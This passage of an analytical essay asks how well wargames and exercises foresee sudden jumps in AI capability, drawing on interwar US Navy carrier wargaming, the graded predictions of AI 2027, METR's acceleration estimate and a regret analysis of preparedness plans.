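METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. Katrina's investigators could use hearings, interviews and internal documents to find out what officials had learned from the Hurricane Pam exercise. Organisers of AI exercises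 will need similar evidence to tell whether people lacked a warning or received one and carried on.

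## What exercises can say about sudden jumps in AI capability

A warning about a capability jump could cover whether AI will suddenly become much more capable, when that will happen, and what would follow. In most exercises, the players determine only what follows. The AI Futures Project's exercise starts in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built. In the second turn of RAND's Two Moonshots, players learn that a company claims to have AGI. In Intelligence Rising, teams can hire more researchers, but the technology tree determines what they can discover.

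An organiser who watches 50 groups react to an AGI announcement learns a lot about how people respond, but the exercise provides no evidence about whether such an announcement will ever come. The responses can still be worth knowing, as one earlier case of gaming with an unproven technology suggests.

### The US Navy's games between the wars

Between 1919 and 1941, the US Navy changed from a fleet dominated by battleships to one based on aircraft carriers. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that wargaming at the Naval War College contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to this change. Officers there moved model fleets across a floor while umpires worked out the damage. According to the US Government Publishing Office's description of the book, the games tested naval aviation in ways the navy's full-scale exercises could not. One reason is that a game can include ships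 that nobody has built. Until late 1927 the navy's only carrier was the *Langley*, a converted coal ship, but players could command several carriers at once.

Nobody knew how often aircraft would hit ships, so the umpires had to assume a hit rate. Some conclusions didn't depend on the rate they chose. Battleships fire continuously, but a carrier has to recover and rearm its aircraft before it can strike again, so the number of aircraft in the first strike matters a great deal. Suppose each aircraft has a 10% chance of a hit, and three hits put an enemy carrier out of action (both figures are invented). A strike by 14 aircraft succeeds about 16% of the time, and one by 42 about 80% of the time. If the true hit rate is half or double the assumed one, the larger strike is still much more likely to succeed.

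Joseph Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925. He had the *Langley*'s crew work out how to operate 42 aircraft instead of about 14. The navy also tried out ideas at sea in its Fleet Problems, large annual exercises described in StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history by Albert Nofi. It held 21 between 1923 and 1940. In the 1929 exercise, Reeves took the new carrier *Saratoga* away from the battleships and launched a mock air attack on the Panama Canal.

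The games explored what would follow if carriers worked, and trials at sea showed how well they worked. Organisers of AI exercises can combine exercises and tests in the same way, by basing the AI abilities in their rules on tests of real models and updating them as new results come in.

It is harder to say how much of the navy's transformation the games caused. In a passage quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History* (2019), Friedman answers the objection that any competent officer would have foreseen the rise of carriers. He says the two other major navies failed to make the same change. Japan built a powerful carrier force but, in his view, did too little to support it.

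That comparison can't isolate the effect of the games, because Japan played them too. According to Wong's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, German officers passed wargaming on to the Japanese in the late 19th century, and it became part of the regular curriculum at Japan's naval staff college. The three navies also differed in other ways. Britain's air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the period, and the Washington treaty of 1922 let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into large carriers.

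Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* puts more weight on the war itself. It describes American carrier aviation as fragile at first, with an uncertain doctrine, until combat experience made it the centre of American sea power. Friedman isn't wholly independent either, since he wrote his history of the games under a government contract and the navy's own history office published it. But the college preserved its records, so other historians can check his argument, and most AI exercises don't offer that kind of check.

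### What surprised Nimitz

Chester Nimitz studied at the college in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war. In a lecture there in 1960, he said that officers had played out the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks near the end.

This is weaker praise than it sounds. If an event comes up in only one game in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 games is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Officers who play that many games will have seen most of what happens later, but also much that never happens, and they won't have learned from the games which events to expect.

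Nimitz was also speaking long after the war, and histories of the Pacific campaign contain other surprises. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island. Japan's best torpedo, later nicknamed the Long Lance, had several times the range of its American equivalents, which the Americans didn't realise. Their own main submarine torpedo often ran too deep or failed to explode, and the navy didn't finish fixing it until late 1943.

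Umpires give a weapon the performance they believe it has, so no amount of play could have revealed that Japan's Long Lance torpedoes were better than expected or that American torpedoes were worse. The navy needed better intelligence to learn about the Long Lance. But kamikaze attacks needed no new technology, so a more imaginative live opponent playing Japan might have proposed crashing ordinary aircraft into ships.

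In an AI exercise, a player may well think of a new way to use an existing model, but a rival lab's secret advance is more like the Long Lance and will be missing from the game unless the organisers happen to guess it.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented attempt to combine exercises with dated forecasts of AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI to write the scenario. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. Because the scenario contains many dated figures, they can compare it with what happened.

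The AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in early 2026. The table shows four of its results. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI fixes real software bugs.

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June | By October |
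| Leading US company's advantage over its competitors | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimated that the measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the progress expected in the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, so events predicted for January 2027 would happen around December 2027.

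The 65% figure depends on how they average the predictions. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative about the overall pace. That is reasonable, but since the choice of method changes the result this much, a difference of ten points doesn't mean much.

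One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion published by Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading said this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting level, not the rate of increase. An outside check in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gave a more favorable assessment, estimating that reality was about one month behind the scenario.

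In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), with about 75% as a working figure. They thought the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been accurate. They considered the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", less accurate because they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects and made computing power a top priority.

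The latest check, by contrast, found that AI was speeding up AI progress more than in the AI 2027 scenario. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (which matches 2 to the power 0.8), five months ahead of the scenario. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace wouldn't surprise it, which would give a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.4 by the same calculation. This is a single measure, so it doesn't mean that events as a whole are running five months ahead of the scenario.

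Probably very little of this record can be credited to the exercises. People forecast revenue and benchmark scores by extending trends, which doesn't require a role-play. The group's exercise now begins later in the story than anything graded so far, so nobody can yet grade the parts its players explore. The wrong prediction about China does concern a government's behaviour, but nobody outside the group can tell whether that chapter came from an exercise.

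### How trends and surveys did

METR's estimate surprised even people who had expected rapid progress. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November at under 4%. The group had run its exercise dozens of times, which may have prepared its members for the consequences of the acceleration but evidently didn't show them how soon it would come.

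Extending a trend at least gives a date, though a sensitive one. The August update uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now U and doubles every d months in this sense, the time it takes to reach a target T is

d × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a target uplift of 20 for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. In surveys, Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026. Using that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the update derives from the same surveys, moves the date to early 2027. A METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful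 were less likely to take part.

The group's expected dates became later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the first three months of 2026. In November, all the forecasters in the group said that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down.

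Not everyone accepts the new dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that, on OpenAI's own research work, the length of task its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would suggest. METR's and Naam's findings may be compatible, since METR's estimate relies on scores on well-specified tests at one company and Naam's argument concerns messier work at another.

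Surveys have also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, however, was about twice what they predicted.

Like exercises, some surveys ask about consequences rather than timing. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. For 2050, the median answer was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These estimates help show how much a jump matters, but they are little help in deciding what anyone should do when one happens.

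In the same survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already out, but it shows how quickly governments can act once they are worried. We might learn more about this from exercises with experienced officials.

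### Are exercises any good at foresight?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that games are among the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures, citing a 2021 study by Gruetzemacher and others. That study relied on experts' opinions of forecasting methods. Experts can judge whether a method seems practical, but testing its accuracy requires comparing its results with later events.

Their study of 43 games, which they describe as the first to report results from this approach, gives themes and changes in the facilitators' views, but no scores. No published study appears to score AI exercises on accuracy the way Green scored role-play on past conflicts. The facilitators admit that even after years of running games about rapid progress, they were emotionally unprepared when a product with tremendous new abilities was released with little warning. They say they were able to rethink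 their views and redirect their work, which would be a real benefit if an outsider could confirm it.

Organisers could easily collect better evidence by asking players, before and after an exercise, for the probability of several events in the next year, such as a government ordering a lab to suspend training. For comparison, a second group would read the briefing without playing. Forecasts are usually scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. A player who moves from 20% to 40% improves their score from 0.64 to 0.36 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.04 to 0.16 if it doesn't. Over many questions, the players' scores would show whether playing had informed them or only made dramatic events feel more likely, as imagining a scenario tends to do.

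Exercises may help most with estimating the chance of a slowdown, which the forecasters deliberately leave out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that its dates assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose the chance of a jump by the end of next year is 60% on that assumption, and there is a 25% chance that governments or companies impose a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. Whether governments would agree to a slowdown depends on how people negotiate, which role-play has some record of predicting.

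### Playing a jump whose date nobody knows

In November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions to METR's report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others were sceptical of both views. An exercise that uses only one of these dates will suit only people who already accept that date.

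Organisers can instead draw the date at random. For example, the facilitator secretly rolls a die at the start of each of six turns, and the jump comes the first time it lands on six. The jump then comes in the first turn in 17% of runs and never comes in 33%. Players can't save all their effort for a jump they know is coming, and they have to decide what preparation is worthwhile while other problems also need money and attention. The organisers learn how many groups had prepared and whether it helped, but the share of runs with a jump isn't a finding, because the die sets the odds.

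Exercises should also present the jump realistically. Many scenarios announce it as a fact, but METR's report gave a wide range, its evidence was redacted, and people publicly disputed what it meant. Organisers could give every group a similar report midway through the game and decide by coin toss whether the acceleration is real. Comparing the groups would show how many ignored a real jump and how many took drastic action over a false alarm. A group that reacts strongly in both cases hasn't shown good judgement, even if it looks well prepared when the jump is real.

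### Two plans and three dates

Suppose a government can afford one of two plans. The quick plan buys emergency equipment and hires a crisis team within six months, but both become outdated. The slow plan trains specialists and rebuilds vulnerable infrastructure over several years. The table uses invented figures to show what percentage of the harm from a jump each plan would prevent. The number in brackets is the plan's regret, meaning how much less harm it prevents than the better plan for that date.

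| Plan | Jump in 6 months | Jump in 2 years | Jump in 5 years | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 40 (0) | 45 (5) | 30 (40) | 40 |
| Slow | 5 (35) | 50 (0) | 70 (0) | 35 |

An exercise can help fill in this table if groups play each plan with each date. Having four groups play each of the six combinations takes 24 runs. Specialists should then estimate the harm without knowing which plan the organisers favour. Their estimates are unlikely to be accurate to within five points, so the two plans are effectively tied if the jump comes in two years.

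Some conclusions don't require probabilities for the dates. Neither plan is better in every column, so people may disagree about the plans because they expect the jump at different times. If one plan were better in every column, they could choose it without agreeing on the date.

The table also shows where to improve a plan. The slow plan does badly in the first column because nothing is ready. Suppose the players point out that the government could agree now, at almost no cost, on who has the authority to order a shutdown, and that this would raise its figure there from 5 to 25 without lowering the others. The government should then adopt the amendment whatever it believes about timing, because the plan would be better at one date and no worse at the rest.

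Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest also needs no probabilities. This rule favours the slow plan, whose largest regret is 35, over the quick plan, whose largest regret is 40. But the result depends heavily on which dates are in the table. Without the five-year column, the quick plan's largest regret falls to 5 while the slow plan's stays at 35, so the rule favours the quick plan. Anyone who includes a date is treating it as worth planning for, even if they don't assign it a probability.

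A rough probability is often enough to choose between the original plans. If the jump comes in six months, the quick plan prevents 35 points more harm than the slow plan. It prevents 5 points less if the jump comes in two years and 40 points less if it comes in five. Let p be the chance that it comes in six months. However the remaining probability is split between the two later dates, the slow plan is better if 35p < 5(1 − p), or p is below 12.5%, and the quick plan is better if 35p > 40(1 − p), or p is above about 53%.

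Only people whose estimate falls between those limits need to argue about the later dates. Adding the shutdown authority to the slow plan raises the limits to 25% and about 73%, so the quick plan can be the better choice only if the chance of a jump within six months is at least 25%.
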